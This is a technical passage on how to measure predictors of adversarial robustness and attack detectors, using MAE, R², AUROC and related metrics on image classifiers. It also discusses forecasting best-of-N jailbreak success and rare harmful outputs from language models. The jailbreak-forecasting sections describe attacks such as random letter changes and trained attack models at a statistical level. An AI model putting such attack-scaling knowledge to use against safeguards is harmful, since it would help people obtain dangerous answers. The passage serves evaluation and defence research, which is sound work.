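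The mean signed error shows whether a predictor overestimates or underestimates on average, but errors of +20 and −20 cancel to zero, so it can't replace the MAE. Papers should report both, ideally with the share of models whose robustness the predictor overestimates and the size of the worst overestimate. When the predicted quantity is attack success instead of robust accuracy, underestimates are the dangerous errors.

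None of the three measures takes the required level into account. If the requirement is 60%, a ten-point error on a model at 20% doesn't change whether it is judged to pass, but a two-point error on a model at 59% can.

### Scores that need converting first

Many predictors don't produce a percentage. RDI runs from −1 to 1, and GREAT Score is meant as a distance. Subtracting either from a robust accuracy of 55% gives a meaningless number, so neither has an MAE until it is converted to a predicted accuracy. The simplest conversion is a straight line, ŷ = a + b·s, where s is the score and a and b are fitted on models whose robust accuracy is already known. The fit holds for only one dataset, one norm and one ε. A larger ε, for example, lowers the same models' robust accuracies without changing their scores.

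The line must be tested on models that were not used to fit it, because fitting chooses a and b to make the errors on the fitted models small. With two models, the line passes through both points, so the error is zero even if the score is random. With five, the RMSE is typically about a third lower on the fitted models than on new ones. This matters a lot because most of these studies use few models.

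### What a useful error has to beat

An MAE of 4 points may be impressive or worthless, depending on how well a trivial method does on the same models. The simplest such method always predicts the average. The next simplest predicts from ordinary accuracy, which any developer already knows.

Ngnawé and colleagues list the ordinary and robust accuracy of 19 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, which is enough to calculate these baselines. Robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 ranges from 36.9% to 67.7%, with a mean of 52.1%. On the fitted line, robust accuracy rises by about 1.9 percentage points for each additional point of ordinary accuracy.

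| Prediction | Tested on | MAE (points) | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the mean | All 19 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Line on ordinary accuracy, fitted to all 19 | All 19 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Same line, refitted each time without the model it predicts | All 19 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Same line, fitted to 14 models | The other 5 | 6.7 | +6.7 |

So a new predictor would have to get below about 4.3 points on these models before it was worth computing. (The zeros in the first two rows follow from the fitting and are no achievement.)

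The five models in the last row are small networks of one design, which Ngnawé and colleagues trained with a common set-up. The other 14 came from a public collection. When each of the five is held out alone, with the other four still in the fit, the line's average error across the five is 2.9 points. When all five are held out together, the error more than doubles and the line overestimates every one. Leaving out one model at a time doesn't reveal this larger error, because close relatives of the missing model stay in the fit. A test of how well a converted score will do on an unfamiliar model should therefore hold out whole families.

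The error would be much larger for an undefended network. If its ordinary accuracy were 95%, the line fitted to all 19 models would predict a robust accuracy of 69%, but the true figure for such networks is usually almost zero at this ε. Ordinary accuracy predicts robustness here only because every model in the list had some form of adversarial training.

### Sampling noise in the reference

The reference itself is a percentage measured on a limited number of inputs. If a model's accuracy under an attack is p over all the inputs it might meet, the figure measured on n random inputs has a standard error of

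$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a measured rate of 55%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 inputs and 0.5 points with 10,000. The 95% interval is therefore roughly 52% to 58% with 1,000 inputs and 54% to 56% with 10,000.

Because of this noise, even a predictor that gave the exact long-run value for every model would show an MAE of about 1.3 points against references measured on 1,000 inputs, and 0.4 points against references measured on 10,000. These figures follow from the average size of a normally distributed error, which is about 0.8 standard errors. If all the models are tested on the same images, the errors in their references will also tend to have the same sign, since an unusually hard set of images lowers every figure. Part of the noise then appears as signed error, which adding more models won't average out.

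More inputs reduce only this kind of error, not the error from a weak attack.

### Attacking 500 images instead of 10,000

The cheapest way to get a value in the right units is to run the attack on fewer images. Ngnawé and colleagues try to improve on this by combining a small attack with the logit margin, the gap between a model's two highest outputs. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Pick 500 of the 10,000 test images at random and estimate the input margin of each with an attack.
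2. Label each of the 500 as vulnerable or not at the chosen ε.
3. Find the logit-margin threshold that best reproduces the robust accuracy of those 500.
4. Count the share of all 10,000 images that the model classifies correctly with a logit margin above that threshold.

Only the first step needs an attack, so the method reduces computation by a factor of about 20. It also needs no conversion fitted on other models, because each model gets its own threshold from its own images.

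They compare the result with the robust accuracy that RobustBench lists, measured with AutoAttack on the full test set, and average the absolute error over ten random subsets. For most models, the average error is below 2 points with as few as 300 attacked images. The error is much larger for the two models whose logit margins correlate poorly with their input margins.

The obvious baseline is to skip steps 3 and 4 and report the robust accuracy on the attacked images. For a model with 55% robust accuracy, sampling noise alone would give this baseline an average error of about 2.3 points with 300 images and 1.7 with 500. An error somewhere below 2 points is better than that, but not necessarily by much. The gain could in principle be large, because 500 attacked images would fix the threshold to within a few tenths of a point if the logit margin ordered images exactly as the input margin does.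 Some of the remaining error probably comes from the attacks, because the threshold depends on FAB while the target comes from AutoAttack, and the two differ by 1.3 points on average for these CIFAR-10 models.

The simple count would be safer for the two models where the method fails, because its error doesn't depend on the logit margin. The 500 attacked images are enough to estimate the correlation between the two margins, and so to tell whether the method fails for a given model.

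### Predicting robustness from the architecture

A more ambitious aim is to predict the value before the network is trained. This matters in neural architecture search, where a program compares thousands of network designs and training and attacking each one would take too much computation. Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023) tested whether quick measurements on an untrained network could make this prediction in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*. Most of these "zero-cost proxies" take one forward and one backward pass on a small batch of images. One of them, jacov, measures how differently the untrained network responds to small changes in different images. Others are as simple as the number of parameters.

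The test used NAS-Bench-201, a catalogue of 15,625 small network designs, of which 6,466 are really distinct. An existing dataset already gave the accuracy of each of these networks, after training, under FGSM, PGD, Square Attack and APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. Lukasik and colleagues gave 15 proxies to a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees. They fitted it on 80% of the designs and tested it on the remaining 20%, using the test R²:

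$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(\hat y_i-y_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

On new models, R² compares the predictor's squared error with that of always predicting the mean, so the mean is built in as a baseline. A perfect predictor gets 1, always predicting the mean gets 0, and a predictor that does worse than the mean gets a negative value. Here R² is no longer the square of a correlation, and unlike a correlation, it penalises predictions that rank the models correctly but are consistently too high or too low.

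| Test R² at ε = 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| FGSM | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| PGD | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| APGD | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Square Attack | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

Robust accuracy is harder to predict than ordinary accuracy in every column. The R² values make the gap look smaller than it is, because R² is based on squared errors. An R² of 0.97 means that the RMSE is 17% of what always predicting the mean would give, while an R² of 0.65 means that it is 59%. Converting either figure to percentage points of accuracy requires knowing how widely the networks' accuracies are spread.

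Single proxies do far worse. With jacov alone, the most important proxy for this task, the test R² for PGD on CIFAR-10 is −0.31, which is worse than always predicting the mean. The same proxy reaches 0.84 for ordinary accuracy. Lukasik and colleagues conclude that predicting robustness takes several proxies, while one can be enough for ordinary accuracy.

They also report a joint R² for predicting both accuracies at once. For PGD on CIFAR-10 it is 0.81, which is the average of the two separate values, 0.65 and 0.97. The other joint values are also averages, to within rounding, so they make the robustness predictions look better than they are.

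"Zero-cost" describes only the measurement on a new design, because the forest first had to learn from about 5,200 networks that had already been trained and attacked. The perturbation is also small, at 1/255 instead of the usual 8/255, and the networks had standard training. At such a small ε, a network's robust accuracy is still correlated with its ordinary accuracy, so a predictor can do fairly well without learning anything specific to robustness.

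Kadlecová, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) found in *Surprisingly Strong Performance Prediction with Neural Graph Features* that several of the proxies largely track the number of convolutions in a design, which is a reason to suspect shortcuts of this sort. Jacov has a rank correlation of 0.8 with ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 among networks with one convolution, but none among networks with five. The researchers therefore describe each design by counting its operations and the connections at each node, and by measuring the shortest and longest paths through it. With 1,024 training networks, these features predict ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 better than the proxies do, and combining the two works best.

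They also use the counts to predict robust accuracy under FGSM and PGD, at ε from 0.1/255 to 1/255. They train on 32 to 1,024 networks, which is more realistic than 5,200. But they judge the predictions by Kendall's τ, which compares rankings. That suits a search program, which only has to find the best design, but it doesn't show whether the predicted values are right.

### Forecasting repeated attacks on language models

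With language models, the number that matters often depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. A common measure is the attack success rate at N attempts (ASR@N), the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts gets a harmful answer. Measuring it at N = 1,000 takes 1,000 attempts per request, so researchers try to forecast it from fewer. Ranking attacks by their success on a single attempt is a poor substitute, because the ranking can change with more attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. Randomly changing letters in the prompt was less successful than a trained attack model on the first attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

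The simple forecast treats the success rate θ̂ observed for each request in n tries as exact, so the forecast chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − θ̂)ᴺ. This can be far too low for requests that never succeeded in the n tries. If the true chance of success is 0.5% per try, there is a 61% chance of seeing no success in 100 tries. The forecast for 1,000 tries is then zero, but the true chance of at least one success is over 99%.

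Feng and colleagues instead assume that the success chances of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit its two parameters to the observed counts. One of them, α, determines how many requests are very hard to break, and the share still unbroken then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). Starting from the measured value at n, the forecast is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR@}N}=1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac nN\right)^{\alpha}$$

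If 60% of requests are broken after 100 tries and α is 0.3, the unbroken share falls from 40% to about 20% by 1,000 tries, so the forecast is that about 80% of requests will be broken by then.

They tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two target models and two automatic judges of whether an answer was harmful, which makes 12 combinations. Forecasting 1,000 tries from 100, their method had an MAE of 1.66 points, against 12.04 for the simple forecast. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the printed values support 1.66.)

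The 86% reduction in error is relative to a weak baseline. By 1,000 tries, most of the success rates are above 87%. Always predicting their mean of 92% would give an MAE of only 7.3 points, though the new method's error is still much lower.

The method slightly overestimates safety. Nine of its 12 forecasts of the attack success rate were too low, one was exact and two were too high, with a mean signed error of −1.4 points. The largest miss was a forecast of 82.5% when the actual rate was 88.6%. The simple forecast overestimates safety much more, and its 12-point error came entirely from forecasts that were too low. The sample of requests also limits how well the method's precision generalizes. At a success rate of 92%, a different set of 159 requests would shift the result by about 2 points through chance alone, which is more than the reported MAE.

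*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar method without relying on any one attack, since the same mathematics describes a model that gets many tries at a mathematics problem. It also fits a Beta distribution to the counts, but allocates more of the budget to the requests that have succeeded least, because those determine the results at large N. The paper measures mean squared error against a reference of 10,000 tries per problem.

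The forecasting methods that Kazdan and colleagues compared failed in different ways. One common method draws a straight line through the success rates on logarithmic axes and extends it, which often predicted impossible rates above 100%. They cut these rates to 100% before computing the error, which makes the method look better than it was. An earlier method based on a distribution stayed within bounds but consistently underestimated success at large N. Underestimating is the dangerous error for jailbreaks, and squared error doesn't distinguish it from overestimating.

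Both groups assume that tries are independent and that each request has a fixed chance of success on every try. An attacker who reads each refusal and adjusts the next prompt breaks those assumptions. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude these adaptive attacks.

### Rare behaviours and the logarithmic scale

Absolute error in percentage points stops being useful when the rate to predict is tiny. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in 10,000 answers and the forecast is once in a million, the absolute error is only about 0.01 points, but the forecast is too low by a factor of 100. For every million requests a service answers, it would expect one dangerous answer and give about 100.

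Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore also report the error in powers of ten, using the average of |log₁₀ p̂ − log₁₀ p|. An error of 1 means the prediction is off by a factor of 10, and an error of 2 means it is off by a factor of 100.

A prompt that almost always gets a refusal may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. One forecasting method measures this chance, p, for each prompt in a test set and estimates the highest p among the many more prompts that a deployed model receives. It rescales each p as ψ = −log(−log p), takes the ten highest values, and fits a straight line between ψ and the logarithm of the share of prompts above it. Extending the line gives the highest value to expect among a larger number of prompts. The method uses only the ten highest values because extreme values of many distributions follow a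 common pattern, even when the distributions differ elsewhere. However, this makes the forecast depend heavily on which ten prompts happened to have the highest values in the test set.

The main experiment covered 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. To save computation, the experiment measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the ψ values instead of only the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 250. On the ordinary scale, all the average errors were below 0.02, so both methods would have looked excellent by that measure.

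Most of the forecasts were also much closer to the truth than the average error suggests. Jones and colleagues came within a factor of 10 on 72% of them. For the overall average to be 1.7 powers of ten, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average.

Jones and colleagues report the direction of error, which is unusual in this literature, and explain that underestimates give developers a false sense of security. Their method's estimates were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, whose underestimates also tended to be larger. The new method's errors therefore tend to be on the safe side, an advantage that the two average errors don't show.

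A smaller, more realistic experiment sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key information. The forecast's average error on the logarithmic scale was 0.17, a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest chance seen in testing would stay the highest. The probabilities were much larger here, which leaves less room for error on this scale. In the most telling cases, no test prompt had more than a 50% chance of producing a harmful answer, but some later prompt did. The forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

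All of these forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and differ only in number. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tests forecasts against real use and separates the sources of error in predicted misbehaviour rates for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Much of the error comes from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and this source dominates in the categories with the highest errors. Another source is change in what users ask, which basing the simulation on the most recent user traffic may reduce. Neither problem would show up in a test that draws its forecasts and its reference from the same pool of prompts.

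## The case for the area under the ROC curve: judging a score at every threshold

The same attack detector might protect a content filter, a face-recognition gate or a car's camera. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, suggest that when an input is flagged, the filter could pass it to a human reviewer, the gate could ask for a second proof of identity, and the car could come to a safe stop. The harm done by false alarms and missed attacks differs greatly between these uses, so each operator would choose a different threshold. Someone who publishes a detector doesn't know who will use it, and a result at one threshold helps only the operators who want that threshold. Researchers therefore usually measure how well the score separates manipulated inputs from ordinary ones at every possible threshold.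 The same argument applies to scores used to find vulnerable clean inputs.

A badly chosen threshold can also make a good score look worthless. Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, trained a small network to recognise manipulated images from a classifier's internal values. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and by convention anything above 0.5 counts as manipulated. At that threshold, a detector trained on FGSM images and tested on equal numbers of ordinary images and images manipulated with a weak version of PGD got 50.4% right, about the same as guessing. But almost all the ordinary images scored below 0.001 and almost all the manipulated ones scored above it, so a threshold of 0.001 would have given over 99% accuracy. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for the same scores was 0.999.

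### Building the curve

Suppose a detector gives four manipulated inputs (the positives) scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five ordinary inputs (the negatives) scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold above 0.9, the detector flags nothing. As the threshold drops past one score at a time, each positive flagged raises the true positive rate (TPR) by 0.25, and each negative flagged raises the false positive rate (FPR) by 0.2.

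| Flag scores of at least | Newly flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | positive | 25% | 0% |
| 0.8 | positive | 50% | 0% |
| 0.7 | negative | 50% | 20% |
| 0.6 | positive | 75% | 20% |
| 0.5 | negative | 75% | 40% |
| 0.4 | negative | 75% | 60% |
| 0.3 | positive | 100% | 60% |
| 0.2 | negative | 100% | 80% |
| 0.1 | negative | 100% | 100% |

Plotting the TPR against the FPR gives a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve for a perfect score goes straight up the left edge and then along the top, so the area under it is 1. The curve for a score unrelated to the class stays near the diagonal, with an area of about 0.5.

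The area consists of five vertical strips, one for each negative, and each is a fifth wide. The strip for the negative at 0.7 is 0.5 high, the strips for 0.5 and 0.4 are 0.75 high, and the last two are 1 high. The total area is (0.5 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.80.

### The area as a share of pairs

The height of each strip is the share of positives that the detector has already flagged, which are the positives that score above that negative. Adding up the strips therefore counts the pairs of one positive and one negative in which the positive scores higher. In the example, the positives at 0.9 and 0.8 each beat all five negatives, the one at 0.6 beats four, and the one at 0.3 beats two. That makes 16 wins in 20 pairs, or 0.80 again. For m positives with scores s⁺ and n negatives with scores s⁻, counting a tie as half a win:

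$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf 1[s_i^+>s_j^-]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[s_i^+=s_j^-]\right)$$

So AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative. It depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all nine scores in the example, or taking their logarithms, changes every threshold but leaves the AUROC at 0.80. Researchers can therefore use it to compare detectors whose scores are on unrelated scales, such as a probability and a number of seconds.

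AUROC is closely related to Kendall's τ, since (1 + τ)/2 is the chance that a score correctly orders a random pair of inputs. AUROC is the same chance when the pair consists of one positive and one negative, so the order within each class doesn't affect AUROC.

Because AUROC uses only the order of the scores, it doesn't help in choosing a threshold. Sterneck and colleagues found a threshold that would have worked, 0.001, by looking at the test results, including the scores of the manipulated images. An operator who had kept the conventional 0.5 would have missed nearly every attack, even though the detector's AUROC was 0.999.

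### Precision-recall area and FPR at 95% TPR

Papers often report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) alongside AUROC. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are positive, and recall is another name for the TPR. AUPR is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls past each positive. In the example, the precision at the four positives is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7, which averages 0.83.

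FPR at 95% TPR is the share of negatives a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the positives. With only four positives, the detector has to catch all four, so the threshold must fall to 0.3 and the FPR is 60%. This measure depends heavily on the lowest-scoring positives, since the detector may miss only one in twenty. If the positive at 0.3 had scored 0.55, the FPR at 95% TPR would have been 20%.

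Class balance affects the AUPR but not the AUROC or the FPR at 95% TPR. If the test contained ten times as many ordinary inputs, with the same scores in the same proportions, every TPR and FPR would stay the same. But the precision at the third and fourth positives would fall to 3/13 and 4/34, and the AUPR would drop from 0.83 to 0.59. The AUPR of a random score is about equal to the share of positives, so it would fall from 0.44 to 0.07. Papers therefore need to report the share of positives with an AUPR. AUPR is useful when the test has the same class balance as real use. Tests of attack detectors rarely have that balance, because researchers usually include about as many manipulated inputs as ordinary ones.

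Treating ordinary inputs as the positive class and reversing the scores leaves AUROC unchanged but generally changes the other two.

### Margin consistency

The fullest use of these measures on vulnerable clean inputs is the study by Ngnawé and colleagues, who score each image by its logit margin and count it as vulnerable if its input margin is at most ε. They call a model margin-consistent if the two margins put every pair of inputs in the same order:

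$$d_{in}(x_1)\le d_{in}(x_2)\iff d_{out}(x_1)\le d_{out}(x_2)$$

where d_in is the input margin and d_out the logit margin. Their theorem is that a model is margin-consistent exactly when, for every ε, some threshold λ on the logit margin perfectly separates vulnerable inputs from robust ones.

To prove this, first suppose the orders agree. For a given ε, let λ be the logit margin of the vulnerable input with the largest input margin. Because the orders agree, every vulnerable input has a logit margin of at most λ, and every robust input has a logit margin above λ. Now suppose the orders disagree on one pair, so that x₂ has the smaller input margin but the logit margin of x₁ is less than or equal to that of x₂. Setting ε to the input margin of x₂ makes x₂ vulnerable and x₁ robust. Any λ high enough to flag x₂ also flags x₁, so no threshold separates them.

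If τ = 1, AUROC is 1 at every ε. The proof also shows that a misordered pair lowers AUROC only when ε falls between the two inputs' margins, which is rare when those margins are close together. A model can therefore misorder many inputs with similar margins and still have a high AUROC.

A network is not guaranteed to be margin-consistent. A classifier's last layer is linear, so the logit margin is nearly proportional to the distance from the decision boundary in feature space if the weight vectors of the different classes are about equally far apart. Ngnawé and colleagues checked this by computing the exact distance, which improved the results only slightly. The harder condition is that the earlier layers preserve distances, so that images near the boundary have features near the boundary. They suggest that this holds approximately, at least in the directions that lead to the boundary, because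 the distance between an image's features and those of its closest adversarial example correlates with both the input margin and the logit margin.

*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) shows that the distance over which a decision is guaranteed to be stable depends on the logit margin divided by the local rate of change of the network's output. Ranking images by logit margin alone therefore assumes that this rate is similar for all of them, which a limit on the rate does not ensure. Suppose one image has a logit margin of 2 that shrinks by 10 per unit of distance towards the boundary, and another has a margin of 1 that shrinks by 2. The boundary is 0.2 away from the first image and 0.5 away from the second, so the logit margin ranks them in the wrong order.

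### Where the measures disagree

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 adversarially trained models, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, at ε = 8/255 under L∞. For the input margins, they used the FAB distances they had checked against AutoAttack.

For 17 of the 19 CIFAR-10 models, τ was between 0.68 and 0.82 and AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98. The CIFAR-100 models did slightly better. WA80 shows the effect of similar pairs. Its τ of 0.74 means that the logit margin orders 87% of all pairs correctly, but its AUROC is 0.97. The table lists some of the models by the paper's labels.

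| Model | Data | τ | AUROC | AUPR | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI0 | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.6749 | 0.7091 | 82.56% |
| XU80 | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.8330 | 0.8050 | 83.42% |
| AL0 | CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.9467 | 0.9598 | 24.93% |
| TR0 | CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 0.9463 | 0.9613 | 30.93% |
| WA80 | CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 0.9682 | 0.9433 | 17.60% |
| AD10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.9786 | 0.9768 | 13.26% |
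| RI1 | CIFAR-100 | 0.83 | 0.9661 | 0.9905 | 18.14% |

The logit margin works badly for two models, DI0 and XU80. XU80 is clearly the better of the two by τ and AUROC. But catching 95% of XU80's vulnerable images means flagging 83% of its robust ones, even though its AUROC of 0.83 might pass for usable. A random score would flag 95%. The rate for DI0 is slightly lower than 83%, so the two ROC curves must cross. XU80's rate is so high because 5% of its vulnerable images have larger logit margins than 83% of its robust images. This makes the score a poor choice for anyone who needs to catch nearly all vulnerable images.

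The measures also conflict for models on which the score works well. AL0 and TR0 have almost the same AUROC, but TR0's FPR at 95% TPR is six points higher, even though its τ and AUPR are better. For AD10, the best CIFAR-10 model in the study, the score has an AUROC of nearly 0.98 but still flags about one robust image in eight at 95% TPR.

WA80 and RI1 show how class balance affects AUPR. Their AUROCs differ by 0.002 and their FPRs at 95% TPR by about half a point, yet RI1's AUPR is almost 0.05 higher. WA80 classifies 92% of images correctly and 67% robustly, so about 25% of its images are correctly classified but vulnerable. Some of its misclassified images are also close to the boundary, so the total share of positives is between 25% and 33%. For RI1, the same calculation gives between 35% and 81%. The true share is probably near the top of that range, since *RAT* (2025), a study of how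 to detect misclassified inputs, finds that they have smaller input margins than correctly classified ones. A random score would therefore have a much higher AUPR on RI1 than on WA80. Ngnawé and colleagues describe AUPR as less sensitive to class imbalance and give 0.5 as its value for a random classifier, but that value is correct only when the classes are equal in size.

The results also held on other kinds of model. For ten CIFAR-10 models trained for L2 robustness, AUROC at ε = 0.5 ranged from 0.956 to 0.990. For five models tested on 1,000 ImageNet images at ε = 4/255, AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, and the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate was between about 25% and 36%.

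Both failures occur in models trained with methods designed to enlarge input margins directly. Such training might push the boundary away from an image without raising the logit margin to match, but two models are too few to establish this. Ding and colleagues' L2 model has a τ of 0.66, which is the lowest in its group but not a failure. Xu and colleagues also used FAB while training their model, so FAB may be less effective against it and label some vulnerable images as robust.

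### Learning a better margin

Ngnawé and colleagues tried to repair the two failures. For each model, they used an attack to estimate the input margins of 5,000 training images, then trained a small network to predict the margin from the model's internal features. They replaced the logit margin with this network's output, which they call a pseudo-margin.

| Model | Score | τ | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR |
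|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI0 | Logit margin | 0.28 | 0.6749 | 82.56% |
| DI0 | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 0.8849 | 51.13% |
| XU80 | Logit margin | 0.43 | 0.8330 | 83.42% |
| XU80 | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 0.9366 | 33.00% |

So the features contain information about the distance to the boundary that the logit margin doesn't capture. The repair made XU80 about as good as the weakest of the other 17 CIFAR-10 models. For DI0, catching 95% of vulnerable images still means flagging half the robust ones, which is worse than one might expect from an AUROC of 0.88.

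The repair requires running an attack on 5,000 images per model. After that, scoring a new image again takes almost no compute. Since the small network learns from attack distances, it would also learn any errors in them.

### Margin consistency in later work

Three papers from 2026 build on the logit margin, but none of them repeats the comparison with attack distances on new adversarially trained models.

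Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied margin consistency to microscope slides of lung tumours in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*. They report Kendall correlations between the logit margin and the margin in feature space of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation. For a linear last layer, the margin in feature space is the logit margin divided by a distance between weight vectors, so we can learn little from these correlations about how far a slide image is from being misclassified.

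In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) correct the logit margin for the local rate of change by dividing it by the largest drop that the gradient at the clean image predicts for a perturbation of size ε. A result above 1 means that the image should survive if the network is close to linear around it. They tested 42 pretrained image encoders, each with a linear classifier on top. In one of these models, they compared images that had scaled margins between 1 and 4 and that a 10-step PGD attack had affected to a similar degree overall. A 200-step PGD attack left 91.7% of the images correctly classified where the network was almost linear, compared with 33.3% where it curved strongly. So even a corrected margin leaves out something important, at least in this model. However, these encoders mostly had ordinary training, and Ngnawé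 and colleagues make their claim only for robust models.

Zhang and colleagues use the logit margin to detect attacks. If a perturbation can change the network's outputs only by a limited amount, an image that has just crossed the decision boundary can't have a large logit margin on the other side. Their detector therefore flags any image whose logit margin is below the largest value an attack of size ε could produce. For ordinary networks that limit is unknown, so they estimate it around each image.

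On a standard CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.5 under L2, one version of this detector flagged 93.6% of ordinary images, which makes it useless there. On the same architecture with adversarial training, it flagged 32.2% and still caught at least 99% of attacks. This fits the idea that logit margins are informative mainly in robust models, although the study measures attack detection, not the ordering of clean images.

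### How attack detectors came to be compared by AUROC

Detectors of manipulated inputs produce different kinds of score, such as the density of features or the time an attack takes. AUROC lets researchers compare them without first agreeing on thresholds. In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) used AUROC to compare their detector with four earlier ones.

Their detector relies on many attacks stopping just after they cross the decision boundary. This leaves the manipulated image very close to the boundary, so a further attack can change its class in fewer steps than an ordinary image usually needs. The detector attacks every incoming image and counts the steps until its class changes. The best version on MNIST and CIFAR-10 uses BIM, which repeats FGSM in small steps.

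Zhao and colleagues tested their detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For a fair comparison, they ran it in each earlier detector's software set-up, using that set-up's networks and attacks. The table gives the CIFAR-10 AUROCs for the BIM version of their detector and two other detectors. One of these measures the local dimensionality of the features around an image, and the other counts how often the predicted class changes when the network is slightly altered. The JSMA attack changes only a few influential pixels.

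| Attack | BIM steps, set-up 1 | Local dimensionality, set-up 1 | BIM steps, set-up 2 | Altered networks, set-up 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.712 | 0.789 | 0.899 | 0.862 |
| BIM | 0.864 | 0.850 | – | – |
| JSMA | 0.955 | 0.948 | 0.989 | 0.968 |
| DeepFool | – | – | 0.990 | 0.961 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.918 | 0.906 |

The BIM version does best in every comparison here except FGSM in set-up 1, but the results vary more between attacks and set-ups than between detectors. Against Carlini-Wagner, the same detector with the same settings has an AUROC of 0.998 in one set-up and 0.918 in the other. This attack is the easiest to detect in set-up 1 and the second hardest in set-up 2. The cause isn't clear because the networks, software and attack settings all differ. One possible cause is a Carlini-Wagner setting that pushes images further past the boundary, which would make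 them harder for this detector to recognise.

Distance from the boundary probably also explains part of the poor result on FGSM. Zhao and colleagues estimated robustness with the CLEVER score for 100 images in set-up 1. The score averaged 0.385 for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 0.274 after FGSM, and 0.0005 after Carlini-Wagner. FGSM's single step can carry an image well past the boundary, while Carlini-Wagner keeps the change as small as it can. Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to the network's low accuracy, 80.3% on test images, which they say makes its ordinary images easy to attack too. Both explanations may be right. An AUROC applies to a specific combination of detector, attack and network, so an average over attacks depends on which attacks the researchers included.

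Some of the earlier detectors in the comparison came with an AUROC but no threshold. Zhao and colleagues did compare their detector at a set threshold with the altered-networks method, whose AUROCs on CIFAR-10 run from 0.86 to 0.97. At its published setting, the altered-networks method caught 90.6% of manipulated images but also flagged 26% of ordinary ones. The BIM version of their detector caught 93.0% with its threshold set to flag no more ordinary images than that. An operator would probably reject both for allowing so many false alarms. Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021) say in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* that earlier detectors in general achieved high accuracy by rejecting many clean images.

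Sterneck and colleagues also chose AUROC as their main measure, and they report values close to 1 for many of their tests. Their detector for one CIFAR-10 network, trained on the weakest of five versions of PGD, had an AUROC of 1.000 against all five. The weakest version has ε = 0.125 and the two strongest have ε = 8. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, even the weakest allows changes about four times as large as the leaderboard's limit of 8/255, and the two strongest could replace the image completely, so perfect detection would not be surprising.

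They also report AUROCs of almost exactly 0 when the attacker can alter the values inside the network before they reach the detector. An AUROC of 0 means that the detector scores every manipulated input as cleaner than every ordinary one. They describe such a detector as entirely inaccurate, but it separates the classes perfectly in the wrong direction, whereas a useless score would get 0.5. Reversing the score would defeat this attack but make the detector fail against the attacks it was built for.

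One of Sterneck and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with the others. On CIFAR-100, their detector had an AUROC of at least 0.999 against attacks made with full access to the classifier. Against attacks made on a substitute network, its AUROC was between 0 and 0.364, and it flagged nearly all of the ordinary images. The false positive rate doesn't depend on the attack, so if both tests used the same detector and threshold, the detector must also have flagged nearly all of the ordinary images in the first test. The AUROC alone could not have shown this, and the researchers give no accuracy for that test.

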